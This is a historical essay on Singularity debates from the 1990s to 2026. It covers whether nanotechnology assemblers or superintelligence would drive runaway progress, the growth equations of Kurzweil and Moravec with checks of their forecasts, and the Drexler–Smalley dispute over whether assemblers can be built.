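Bostrom's two claims are compatible if the period with assemblers but no superhuman minds is short. Engineers would then have far better factories but would still design at human speed. Superintelligence would follow and bring about the Singularity. The claim that nanotechnology is not enough would then be about the cause of the Singularity and would make little difference to its date. The claim would matter in practice only if the software for superintelligence was very hard to write and uploading also failed.

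The difficulty of design also weakens one of Bostrom's routes from nanotechnology to superintelligence. Uploading requires instruments that can record a brain in fine detail, and he expected such complex medical devices to take a long time. Computers are easier to design; a memory chip, for example, repeats one small circuit billions of times, so the design work does not grow in proportion to the number of parts. Assemblers might therefore produce enormous computing power years before they could produce a brain scanner.

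However, more computing power does not by itself create a mind. Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen commenters, pointed out that a program with the intelligence of a small insect, given a million times more memory and speed, would be like many very fast insects. Bostrom's bet on neural networks has held up better than this objection, since they underlie today's most capable AI systems. But those systems run on conventional chips, so their success supports his view that hardware helps, but not his view that assemblers would supply it.

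Faster manufacturing does not by itself make invention keep accelerating. Suppose a new medical device takes ten years: six for design, three for testing and one for setting up production. Instant production would save one year. If cheap prototypes also halved the time for design and testing, the project would take four and a half years. Invention would be a little over twice as fast, but it would stay at that speed, because nothing in the example makes the next project quicker than this one.

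This argument shows that design has to become faster, but not that only a superintelligence could speed it up. The Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes molecular nanotechnology, also expects product design to be perhaps the largest cost once materials and energy come to tens of cents per kilogram. It concludes that the most useful AI would be a system that does engineering and technical work, without necessarily reproducing the full range of human thought. Bostrom's four cases don't separately include this combination of assemblers and narrow design software, which is what Drexler had in mind.

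How far such software could go depends on the product. An airliner has to suit pilots, passengers and safety inspectors, so its designer needs to understand people. Making a processor faster is a much simpler goal, and a program can test a design by calculation. Processors are also the product that matters most to Drexler's loop. Narrow software might therefore be enough to start a runaway in computing, even while most other products still needed human designers.

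### Why progress might level off

In his replies to the commenters, Vinge agreed with Bostrom that there would be no Singularity without superintelligence. Bostrom still expected very fast progress in a world that had only nanotechnology, but Vinge thought tools and design problems would become so complex that overall progress would level off, as in Stent's golden age.

Elsewhere in the replies, Vinge suggested how this might happen, with a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". (Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years.) Under Vinge's rule, the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of hardware power adds the same fixed amount. A million-fold improvement in hardware, or about 20 doublings, would add only 20 of these amounts. Vinge did not claim that the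 rule was true, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

Even if it were true, the rule alone would not make progress level off. Let H be the power of the hardware, measured in units that make it greater than 1, and suppose its proportional growth rate depends on how good the design software is:

H′/H = c ln H

Here c is a positive constant and ln is the natural logarithm. Under this rule ln H grows exponentially, so H grows faster than any exponential. Its doubling times keep shrinking, but H does not reach infinity in finite time. Growth slows only if design problems also get harder as hardware becomes more powerful. If their difficulty rises in proportion to H, for example, the growth rate becomes c ln H / H, which falls steadily once H is above about 2.7, and each doubling then takes longer than the last. Vinge's golden age therefore depends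 more on how quickly design gets harder than on the logarithm in his rule.

He took the possibility seriously. In a message of mid-September 1998, he ranked a very fast takeoff as the most likely outcome. The second most likely, in his view, was that there would be no Singularity at all because people would fail to manage complexity.

### Max More's surge

The philosopher Max More doubted that even superintelligence would transform the world quickly. A fast human-level mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments, and it would need the cooperation of slower people. A few such minds would make little difference, and even millions working together would bring "impressively swift improvements" rather than a sudden break. More also saw no reason why human-level machines should easily design something much better than themselves, since human scientists had not yet managed it.

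Even if a superintelligence appeared, it would need money, suppliers and organisations, and would often have to work at their pace. More compared this with business computing, where companies used computers for decades before seeing clear gains in productivity, because they first had to reorganise their work. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

More wrote that physical changes would take time unless "full-blown nanotechnology and robotics" already existed when superintelligence arrived. The order in which the two arrive therefore matters more in his account than in Bostrom's. A superintelligence could start building at once if assemblers already existed, but otherwise it would have to develop them in existing laboratories, only as fast as experiments and suppliers allowed.

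Assemblers would remove only some of the delays that More described. They would shorten the time between a finished design and a finished product and reduce dependence on suppliers. People would still need permission to build on someone else's land, and would still have to persuade hospitals to use new treatments. A superintelligence would also face many of these delays unless it could act without people's consent. More's forecast of a surge therefore rests on assumptions about power as well as engineering.

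Vinge replied that he still expected a very fast transition. He added that a slow one would be much safer, and that he hoped for it.

### Hanson's two objections

In his own comment, Hanson questioned whether greater intelligence would make progress accelerate at all. He wrote that some people imagine an engineer who redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter, then does the same again, a little faster each time, and that they assume the task never gets harder. If the first improvement takes a month and each later one takes about 1 per cent less time than the one before, the whole endless series takes 101 months, or just under eight and a half years. This is the φ = 2 case of the growth equation.

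The explosion depends on the task staying equally hard. If each improvement takes 1 per cent more work than the last, the extra work cancels the engineer's extra speed. Every improvement then takes a month, and intelligence doubles about every 70 months, which is ordinary exponential growth. If each takes about 2 per cent more work, progress slows, with the first doubling taking 100 months and the next taking 200.

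Hanson gave several reasons to expect problems to get harder. People look for the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and further years of study eventually add less. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job and then more slowly. Engineers had used better computers to design chips for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, which Hanson explained by writing that "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

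The chip example is the most relevant to Drexler's loop because computers help design better computers. This process had run for decades and produced steady exponential growth. However, people still did the hardest parts of the work, so the example may be weak evidence about a loop that runs without them. Damien Sullivan, another commenter in the open debate, wrote that engineers probably could not have designed the chips of 1998 without the previous generation, but he saw no reason for the process to become explosive rather than exponential.

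Hanson's other objection was that a higher level of output does not imply a higher growth rate. If thinking becomes faster or smarter once, some kinds of production become cheaper once and world output jumps, but it does not have to grow any faster afterwards. Design-ahead on its own is a one-time gain of this kind. For example, if an economy with an output of 100 grows by 3 per cent a year, a sudden gain of 20 per cent raises its output to 120. After ten years, output is 161 instead of 134, which is still a gain of 20 per cent and equals about six years of ordinary growth.

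The objection applies less well to machines that copy themselves. A factory that can double its own capacity every day can keep increasing its output for as long as energy and materials last, so the gain is more than a one-time saving. Hanson allowed for something similar when he wrote that growth could spurt if uploads removed the biological limits on how fast people reproduce. His argument is therefore stronger against faster thinking alone than against faster thinking combined with nanofactories.

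Hanson (1998) had already considered a change of growth rate that June in a separate essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, which describes two modes of growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's preference for spending now instead of later limits investment. In the fast mode, investment pays so well that only the world's total wealth limits it. Based on historical trends, Hanson suggests that the economy might switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half.

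During the open debate, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted a milder form of Vinge's claim, that progress after superintelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" rather than unknowable. Another participant, Hal Finney, argued that computers would eventually do most of the world's thinking. Hanson answered that if computing power then kept growing at its existing rate, the doubling time might be about two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge. Growth at that rate would still be roughly ten times as fast as the world economy's at the time, so much of their disagreement was about how extreme a change had to be to count as a Singularity.

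### Brown's conditions for a runaway led by nanotechnology

The Extropians kept discussing nanotechnology after Hanson's debate ended. On 11 January 1999 Billy Brown, a certified systems engineer, posted a short list of conditions under which nanotechnology could lead to a runaway (Brown 1999, *RE: Major tech/now and tomorrow*). The list is useful because it separates assumptions that Drexler had usually made together.

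| Condition | Brown's view in 1999 | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Automated engineering is very easy | Existing design tools had taken decades to develop, and better ones would have to come much faster | Extra computing power does not produce many more designs |
| Nanotechnology design is manageable | Too close to call | Designers can prepare only simple devices |
| Computers are very fast | Likely to hold fairly soon | Designers cannot simulate complex devices before they build them |
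| Assemblers are very hard to build | Not especially likely | The first assembler arrives before many designs are waiting |

By automated engineering, Brown meant an AI that could design a device from a description of what it should do. By fast computers, he meant machines that could quickly simulate the motion of millions of atoms, which was well beyond the computers of the time. If all four conditions held, advanced designs would accumulate with nobody able to build them. The first group with an assembler would then build them and suddenly gain power. It would use the assembler to make better computers, then use those computers to design even better ones.

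Another member of the list thought none of this was new, arguing that people had always been able to draw what they could not yet build, as Leonardo had with tanks, and that the United States had used its lead in computers in much the same way between 1940 and 1990. Brown replied by asking whether Leonardo could have designed a space shuttle. Brown argued that advanced nanotechnology would involve systems far more complex than anything people had built, so human designers would not get beyond "baby steps". But if engineering were automated, a sudden increase in computing power would suddenly increase design ability.

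This feedback also increases the advantage of a head start. Suppose two groups follow the same growth path, but one starts a year earlier. If both grow exponentially at 10 per cent a year, the leader always has about 1.1 times as much capacity as the follower. In the φ = 2 case, where capacity speeds up its own improvement, the ratio is 1.2 after five years, 2 after nine years and 13 after nine years and eleven months. Brown concluded that the others could begin to close the gap only when the leaders reached the limits of what was possible.

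Anders Sandberg had questioned this kind of scenario in the 1998 discussion. He thought it assumed that nanotechnology would improve very quickly with little investment or skill from its users, even though making a powerful device does not guarantee that anyone can use it well. He also expected prototypes and competing groups to appear well before the technology was finished. He pointed out that the United States built nuclear weapons first but could not stop other countries from building them.

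Some of Brown's conditions also make others less likely. Fast computers and excellent design software should help chemists design a route to the first assembler, as Drexler had argued, which would leave less time for other designs to accumulate. A long delay is plausible only if the obstacle is something that software cannot easily remove, such as slow laboratory work. Almost 28 years after the post, nobody has built an assembler, so the condition that Brown considered unlikely has held so far. But a delay creates a large stock of designs only if people spend it designing molecular machines in detail, and companies have little reason to pay for plans they cannot build or test.

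## 2000 to 2006: the Singularity defined by genetics, nanotechnology and computing together

In 1990s debates, nanotechnology and superhuman minds were rival explanations of how a Singularity might come about. Around 2000, a broader definition became common, in which several technologies advance together and speed each other up. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to popularise it. But he still dated the Singularity by the growth of machine intelligence, and his equations describe knowledge and computing power, not machines that build other machines.

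### Definitions by cause, predictability and speed

Anders Sandberg kept an online glossary of terms used by people who hoped to improve humans through technology. In July 1997 he referred a member of the Extropians list to it and named AI and nanotechnology among the terms related to the Singularity. The glossary defines the Singularity as a short period in which humanity's development accelerates enormously, "powered by nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI, and perhaps uploading", until nobody can reliably conceive of what comes next. Vinge's four routes had all led to greater minds, but Sandberg's list puts nanotechnology first and treats it as a source of acceleration in its own right. The definition doesn't specify whether all these technologies are necessary. If any one of them is enough, a world with assemblers but no superhuman minds could have a Singularity, a possibility that Vinge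 and Bostrom both denied.

Nanotechnology Now, a news site, quotes Sandberg's definition and then gives its own, which does not mention nanotechnology. It defines the Singularity as the stage when "we can no longer predict the ramifications" of technology, and it expects the changes to be mostly good. The page also quotes a definition from the site Singularity Watch, in which technological change becomes effectively instantaneous from the viewpoint of biological humans. These definitions describe different events. A nuclear war could make the future unpredictable while setting technology back, and the replicators in Drexler's bottle would multiply very fast but predictably until the chemicals ran out.

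The Australian writer Damien Broderick called the Singularity the Spike, after the shape of a graph of accelerating change. SF Encyclopedia lists his book *The Spike* (1997) as one of two book-length nonfiction treatments of the theme. He summarised his view in 2006 in *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, a set of articles in the magazine The Futurist introduced by Tucker. Broderick expected nanotechnology to let people copy "the very engines of productivity" cheaply. This might end poverty, but it might also leave bored young men fighting in gangs, and portable nanofactories could make weapons for anyone. He did not consider this great rise in productive capacity to be the Singularity itself. He thought its dangers were predictable, and that the truly unforeseeable changes of the Singularity would probably overwhelm them.

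### Joy's essay and the convergence report

The abbreviation GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, became widely known through *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay about the dangers of these fields. Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, described how a conversation with Kurzweil in 1998 had alarmed him. His position made it hard for readers to dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He grouped the three fields because engineered organisms, robots and nanobots (robots built at the molecular scale) could all copy themselves, so a single one could become many, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once.

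Joy compared these technologies with twentieth-century weapons. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. He feared that GNR technologies would require only knowledge, so small groups could use them to cause enormous destruction. This is most plausible once someone else has developed the technology. A stolen replicator design would be of little use to a group without an assembler, and building the first assembler might take a large laboratory many years.

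In Joy's essay, as in Drexler's gray goo scenario, the number of copies grows out of control. Joy also treats nanotechnology as a source of computing power. He had expected Moore's law to reach physical limits around 2010, but progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as switches, persuaded him that it could continue for another 30 years. By 2030, he wrote, people could probably build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He feared that this would be enough for intelligent robots.

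A US government-sponsored report of 2002, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, grouped nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science under the abbreviation NBIC. This was a similar set of fields, but the report's editors, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation, had a different purpose: they hoped to improve health, learning and work. They argued that the fields were coming together because researchers could now study and manipulate cells, circuits and materials at the same tiny scale. Shared tools can make every field more productive without starting a runaway process. For example, a microscope that helps both biologists and chip designers does not by itself speed up the development of the next microscope.

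### What each technology does in Kurzweil's account

Kurzweil combined Joy's three fields with a theory of why technology accelerates. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that the Singularity results from the interplay of many technological revolutions, "not from the exponential explosion of computation alone." In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined it, without naming any technology, as a future period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his article for Tucker's collection in *The Futurist*, he explained what each of the three fields is supposed to contribute.

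Genetics comes first in Kurzweil's account. He expected drugs that switch individual genes on or off, and thought society would feel the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020. But he thought biology was limited because living things are made of proteins, which are weaker and slower than the materials engineers could use. In his account, genetics benefits from faster computers but does little to speed up the other two technologies. Its main purpose is to keep people alive until something better is available. John Smart, another contributor to the collection, doubted that genetics could raise human abilities beyond their natural limits, and expected people to lose interest in trying once they had better machines.

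Nanotechnology would follow about a decade later. It would make almost any physical product on demand, and nanobots in the bloodstream would destroy germs and repair DNA. Nanobots in the brain would add fast artificial connections to the slow biological ones and link people directly to machine intelligence. Robotics, by which Kurzweil meant AI in all its forms, would be the last and most important of the three revolutions.

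Kurzweil asked whether nanotechnology or strong AI, meaning AI that at least matches human thinking, would come first. Strong AI could solve the remaining design problems of assemblers, and nanotechnology could supply the computers that strong AI needs. Nanobots could also travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections for programmers to copy. This combines Drexler's loop with his argument about copying the brain. Kurzweil expected each field to help the other, with the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025 and strong AI in 2029.

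J. Storrs Hall, whose slow replicator is described above, disagreed about the order and thought AI would arrive well before nanobots could scan a brain neuron by neuron. He also thought that programs able to learn for themselves "could happen easily in the next decade". He was right about the order, since neural networks trained on large collections of examples began to win image-recognition contests in 2012 and nobody has yet scanned a brain with nanobots.

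### The date depends on machine intelligence

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil put the Singularity in 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. Other statements from the time also compared machine intelligence with human intelligence. In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil (2005) began his answer by predicting that machines would match human intelligence within 25 years and then "soar past it". The host of an online event, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), told the audience that the term referred to growth in technology leading to a superhuman machine.

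Kurzweil's broad definition is therefore less centred on nanotechnology than it looks. Assemblers that made everyone rich in 2025 would not have brought his Singularity forward unless they also led to more machine intelligence. He wrote in the Futurist article that nanotechnology is "powerful but not necessarily intelligent", and that people could at least try to manage it, but that nobody could control a superintelligence. His date still depends on nanotechnology indirectly, because it required computing to keep getting cheaper for four decades, and he expected molecular circuits to take over when ordinary chips could not shrink any further.

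### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil called his theory the law of accelerating returns. Each stage of an evolutionary process, including technology, provides better tools for the next, so progress speeds up. In the book's appendix, Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, turned this into equations. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a given sum of money buys. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power:

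V = c₁W

W′ = c₂V

The constants c₁ and c₂ are positive. Putting the first equation into the second gives W′ = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially.

But Kurzweil's data showed doubling times getting shorter. By his count, computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by its end. He explained the change by adding N, the resources that people spend on computing, and assuming that N also grows exponentially:

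N = c₃e^(c₄t)

W′ = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The proportional growth rate of knowledge, W′/W, now rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. If resources double every ten years and knowledge currently doubles every year, knowledge will double about every six months ten years from now and about every three months twenty years from now.

The extra acceleration comes entirely from N. If spending levelled off, growth would become exponential again. Spending on computers cannot outgrow the economy forever. Computer companies had revenues of about 2 per cent of world output in 2005. If that share doubled every seven years, it would reach 100 per cent in about 40 years, and N could then grow only as fast as the whole economy. Sandberg objects that if better technology makes the economy richer, N should depend on W instead of following a fixed schedule, and that any such feedback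 would make the model reach infinity in finite time.

Kurzweil also fitted a formula to the history of computing, from mechanical calculators to microchips. It gives S, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
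| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | about 10^16, his estimate for one human brain | 11 months |
| 2049 | about 10^26, his estimate for all human brains | 8 months |

The forecast for 2023 was too high. In late 2022 the chip company Nvidia began selling a graphics card, the RTX 4090, for $1,599. It can do about 83 trillion calculations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, or 52 trillion for each $1,000, roughly 1/200 of what the formula predicts. Counting the less precise arithmetic that AI programs often use would reduce the shortfall to a factor of about 20. Although computing kept getting cheaper, its doubling time did not continue to shrink.

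### When feedback leads to infinity

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec used similar equations to ask when such feedback would produce a true mathematical singularity. His *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) began with a more optimistic assumption than Kurzweil's, that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W. For example, if one discovery halves the number of steps in a calculation and another doubles the number of switches on a chip, together they make the computer four times as fast.

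If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, W rises in a straight line and V rises exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research instead, W′ = V, and V becomes infinite at a definite date. Moravec considered it most realistic to add the two contributions:

W′ = 1 + V

The 1 stands for people and V for computers. If time is measured so that V becomes infinite at t = 0, the solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1). Suppose computing power doubles every two years while people do nearly all the work. Fourteen years before t = 0, computers contribute less than 1 per cent as much as people. They contribute equally two years before t = 0, and almost ten times as much as people three and a half months before it. In this model, anyone who watches only the computers' share of research has little warning of the runaway.

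Moravec then decided that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it, and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. He tried weaker assumptions and found that the singularity remained when V rose as e to the square root of W, and even as W², but disappeared when V was proportional to W, as in Kurzweil's first model. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, mapped the boundary between these outcomes more closely, using a single quantity x that starts at 1.

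| Growth rule | Solution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| x′ = x | e^t | Exponential growth |
| x′ = x(1 + ln x) | e^(e^t − 1) | Double exponential growth, always finite |
| x′ = x(1 + ln x)² | e^(t/(1 − t)) | Infinite at t = 1 |
| x′ = x^1.01 | (100/(100 − t))^100 | Infinite at t = 100 |
| x′ = x² | 1/(1 − t) | Infinite at t = 1 |

Very small differences in the rule therefore decide whether growth ends in infinity. Kurzweil knew this, and in the appendix he preferred the second rule in the table for two reasons. He argued that doubling the size of the internet makes it more valuable to each user but not twice as valuable, so its total value grows as n ln n for n users. (The solution he printed, e^(e^t), differs slightly from the exact one in Moravec's table.) He also found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a universe with finite resources. This second reason is as weak as Hakenes and Irmen's,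 since a rule can be accurate for decades without holding forever.

Hal Finney criticised Moravec's approach on the Extropians list in November 1999, doubting that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected research to bring diminishing returns and thought it would become harder to coordinate more computers and people. The effect of diminishing returns depends on how computing power (V) is assumed to grow with knowledge (W). If V = e^W and knowledge grows at a rate proportional only to the square root of computing power, V still reaches infinity in finite time, but takes twice as long. If V is proportional to W, the same diminishing returns make growth slower than exponential.

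All these equations describe the rate of invention and assume that new knowledge immediately becomes better hardware. They leave out factories, experiments and raw materials. Without assemblers, every round of improvement has to wait years for people to build and equip new chip plants.

### Objections to the curves

*The Six Epochs* plots major events since the origin of life to show that acceleration is much older than computers. The horizontal axis gives the time before the present and the vertical axis the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales, where each step means ten times as many years. The events fall close to a straight line. Kurzweil argued that the pattern did not depend on his choice of events, because fifteen lists from other sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, also produced it.

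However, all the lists date from the twentieth or twenty-first century, and people remember recent events in more detail. Suppose someone picks one event from 10 billion years ago, one from a billion, and so on down to ten years ago. The time to the next event is always nine tenths of the time before the present, which produces a perfectly straight line. A historian who chose events the same way in 1500 would also have got a straight line, with the fastest change in about 1500. Readers therefore can't tell from such a graph whether change really accelerated or whether the pattern comes from how people choose events.

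The physicist Theodore Modis had combined the lists into 28 milestones. According to Sandberg, Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to the data, in which growth first speeds up and then slows down, and concluded that the rise in complexity was about half over. Kurzweil instead used the data to argue that the rate of major innovation was doubling every decade. Modis later objected that the lists were not independent of one another and that Kurzweil's method was unsound. Sandberg adds that people who already believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to try to fit a model of it.

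Kurzweil accepted that individual technologies follow S-shaped curves. In his 2001 essay he argued that computing had already gone through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each new one had taken over as the last reached its limits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to follow. To critics who said resources would run out, he replied that matter and energy would not limit computing in the twenty-first century. It is reasonable to expect another replacement in a field with several possible successors, but four past replacements do not guarantee a fifth.

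The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, argued that such growth cannot last in practice and that Kurzweil's reasoning, taken literally, "quickly veers into the absurd". Kurzweil measured progress in years, with one year equal to the progress made in a year at the 2000 rate. He wrote that the world would make 20 years of progress by 2014 and another 20 in the next seven years. His rule was that the rate doubles every decade. Under that rule, successive 20-year steps take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their sum has no limit, so progress never becomes infinite. The twenty-first century would contain about 15,000 years of progress, not far from his figure of 20,000. If each step instead took half as long as the one before, starting with the 14 years to 2014, the steps would add up to 28 years and progress would be infinite in 2028. A more basic problem is that nobody has defined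 a year of progress well enough to check whether the rate has doubled.

The argument for nanotechnology is weakest where it extends trends in chips to molecular machines. In his Futurist article, Kurzweil reported that the working parts of technology were shrinking by a factor of more than four per decade, and inferred that most electronic and many mechanical devices would have parts below 100 nanometres by the 2020s. But molecular machines need more than small parts. Chipmakers use light to print billions of small parts at once, and none of those parts can pick up a molecule and bond it to another. Kurzweil acknowledged that structures able to assemble similar structures were "an essential step" and were still missing.

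His favourite success story is the sequencing of the human genome. According to *The Six Epochs*, scientists in 1990 had spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of it, and sceptics expected the rest to take a century. But if the amount read each year doubles, the whole genome takes less than 14 years. This extrapolation was possible because the method already worked and researchers only had to speed it up. The same reasoning did not apply to assemblers, because none existed in 1990 and so there was no starting amount to double.

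### Kurzweil's forecasts and what happened

One of Kurzweil's forecasts can now be checked almost exactly. In the 2001 essay he recalled a Nobel Prize winner who had said that nobody would see self-replicating nanoengineered devices for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that they required about a century of progress at the rate of the time, but said that acceleration would fit it into 25 calendar years, which leads to about 2025. (Doubling the rate every decade would actually take 30 years, though he also expected the acceleration itself to increase.)

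| Forecast | Expected date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating nanoengineered devices (2001) | about 2025 | Nobody has built one |
| The most important breakthroughs in nanotechnology (2006) | around 2025 | No assembler or nanofactory exists |
| Nanotechnology that makes almost any product from cheap raw materials (2005) | 2020s | Not achieved, with three years left |
| Nanobots that scan the brain from inside (2001) | by 2030 | Not achieved |
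| Strong AI (2006) | 2029 | Not yet due, but much closer than assemblers |

Kurzweil's forecasts for simpler nanotechnology did better. In 2006 he expected nanoparticles to carry drugs to chosen places in the body, and since 2020 people have received billions of doses of COVID-19 vaccines that use fatty nanoparticles to carry RNA into cells. But medicine often moved more slowly than he hoped. The Futurist article mentioned a drug-releasing implant from MicroCHIPS that might be on sale by 2008 if trials went well, but researchers did not publish its first human trial until 2012.

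In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. He expected nanobots to connect people's brains to computers in the 2030s, slightly later than the date of around 2030 in his earlier writing. The argument for nanobots changed more than the date. Because AI has advanced without the help he expected from nanotechnology, the forecast now depends much more on his other suggestion, that AI will solve the design problems of assemblers.

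## 2001 to 2026: the dispute over whether assemblers can be built

Drexler's loop and Kurzweil's timetable both assume that a machine can bring reactive molecules to chosen places and reliably form the intended bonds. Between 2001 and 2003 the chemist Richard Smalley publicly denied this. Physicists then asked whether such machines would keep working once built. For years neither side had experiments that could settle the dispute, but since late 2025 a Canadian company has reported laboratory results directly relevant to it.

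### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley, a professor at Rice University, won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms. In his September 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he asked how soon Drexler's nanometre-scale robots would arrive and answered "never".

The electrons that hold atoms together respond to everything around them, so inserting one atom changes the forces on all the others nearby. Smalley concluded that a machine would need a separate arm to control each atom around the reaction site. The site is only about a nanometre across. A cube of diamond that size contains about 176 atoms, and the tips of the arms would also be made of atoms, so the arms would not all fit. He called this the fat fingers problem.

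The sticky fingers problem is Smalley's objection that an arm would often fail to release an atom in the right spot. The arm has to bond to the atom to carry it, and the atom will stay on the arm unless its bond to the workpiece holds while its bond to the arm breaks. Hal Finney, who posted excerpts from the article online, said it held little new for people who already knew Smalley's criticisms.

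Drexler replied in an open letter. Chemical & Engineering News printed it with three further letters between the two men in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced by Baum (2003). Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers for individual atoms. Enzymes and ribosomes form precise bonds without them, because each atom in a molecule already has neighbours that hold it in place. A machine would only have to hold the molecule and present it in the right position. One of his proposed reactions also deals with the problem of atoms sticking to the tool. The tool inserts a reactive carbon group into a strained double bond on the workpiece. The tool then twists by 90 degrees to break part of its bond to the carbon, and pulls away to break the rest.

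Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but objected that enzymes need water and that living things have never used them to make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He asked what would replace water, which helps shape enzymes and steer their reactions. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and would instead use conveyors and positioning devices to bring molecules together. He said that groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site could imitate the effects of a solvent or catalyst, and that keeping other reactive molecules out of reach would prevent most side reactions.

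Smalley made a better argument in his last letter than the one about fingers. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Two molecules with 30 atoms between them have 90 coordinates, three for each atom. An arm that holds one molecule rigidly sets only six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation, and the forces between the atoms determine the rest. Drexler had written that if a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose another product. Smalley expected the working combinations to form "a very, very short list".

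Drexler and Smalley agreed that a separate finger for each atom would never work. They did not settle how many reactions a machine could perform without water. That question matters more because a machine that copies itself needs a reliable reaction for every material in its own arms, motors and computer. Smalley also wanted the idea dismissed because he feared that talk of runaway nanobots would turn the public against nanotechnology, and he ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children.

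### Surfaces, vibration and friction

The physicist Richard Jones saw the machines as a bigger obstacle than the chemistry. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he listed problems that researchers could start to investigate. He pointed out that atoms at a surface lack some of the neighbours they would have inside a crystal, so they often shift into a new arrangement. Some small diamond clusters, for example, form an outer layer of graphite-like carbon. Much of a nanoscale gear would lie close to its surface. In a diamond cube two nanometres wide, almost 40 per cent of the volume is within one bond length of the outside. The software used for the published gear designs assumed that a part was stable if every atom had the right number of bonds and no bond was too distorted.

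In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of the main advocates of diamond-based nanomachinery, answered a later magazine article by Jones. They wrote that most nanodiamonds do not turn to graphite if other atoms, such as hydrogen, cap the loose bonds at the surface. This is a good answer for compact lumps of diamond, but a weaker one for thin or strained shapes such as gear teeth, where Jones expected the limits to lie.

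Heat also makes every part vibrate. For a part on a support of stiffness s, the typical displacement is

x = √(k_B T / s)

where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. If ten such parts form a chain, the far end moves by about 0.064 nanometres, because each part adds its own vibration. Jones accepted that *Nanosystems* handled this calculation correctly, and that it showed the tip of an arm could stay within less than an atom's width of its target. But Drexler had not done the same for a complete mechanism on supports that also vibrate. Freitas and Merkle replied that diamond motors, unlike biological ones, do not need thermal vibration in order to run. That is true, but it does not show that the vibration would be harmless.

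The argument about friction was more evenly balanced. Freitas and Merkle pointed to experiments on superlubricity, in which two surfaces slide with very little friction because their atoms do not line up. Jones agreed that friction between clean, mismatched diamond surfaces should be low, but he worried about the total, because nanomachines would have huge internal surface areas and run at very high power. He cited a 1992 simulation of sliding diamond in which friction was much higher than *Nanosystems* estimated. Extra friction would produce extra heat, which would also make the surfaces more likely to rearrange.

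Another of the six problems is getting raw materials into a sealed machine. Stray water or oxygen would react with the exposed tools, so the interior has to be extremely clean. Freitas and Merkle wrote that the gears would sit inside sealed housings, but a factory still needs an opening for its supplies. One kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^25 carbon atoms. If the inlet admitted one foreign molecule for every 10^15 carbon atoms, 50 billion foreign molecules would enter while the factory made that kilogram. Several filters in a row could do far better if a molecule that gets past one is no more likely than others to get past the next. Living cells have selective pumps in their membranes, but Jones noted that these pumps are flexible and that cells can tolerate the pumps' errors.

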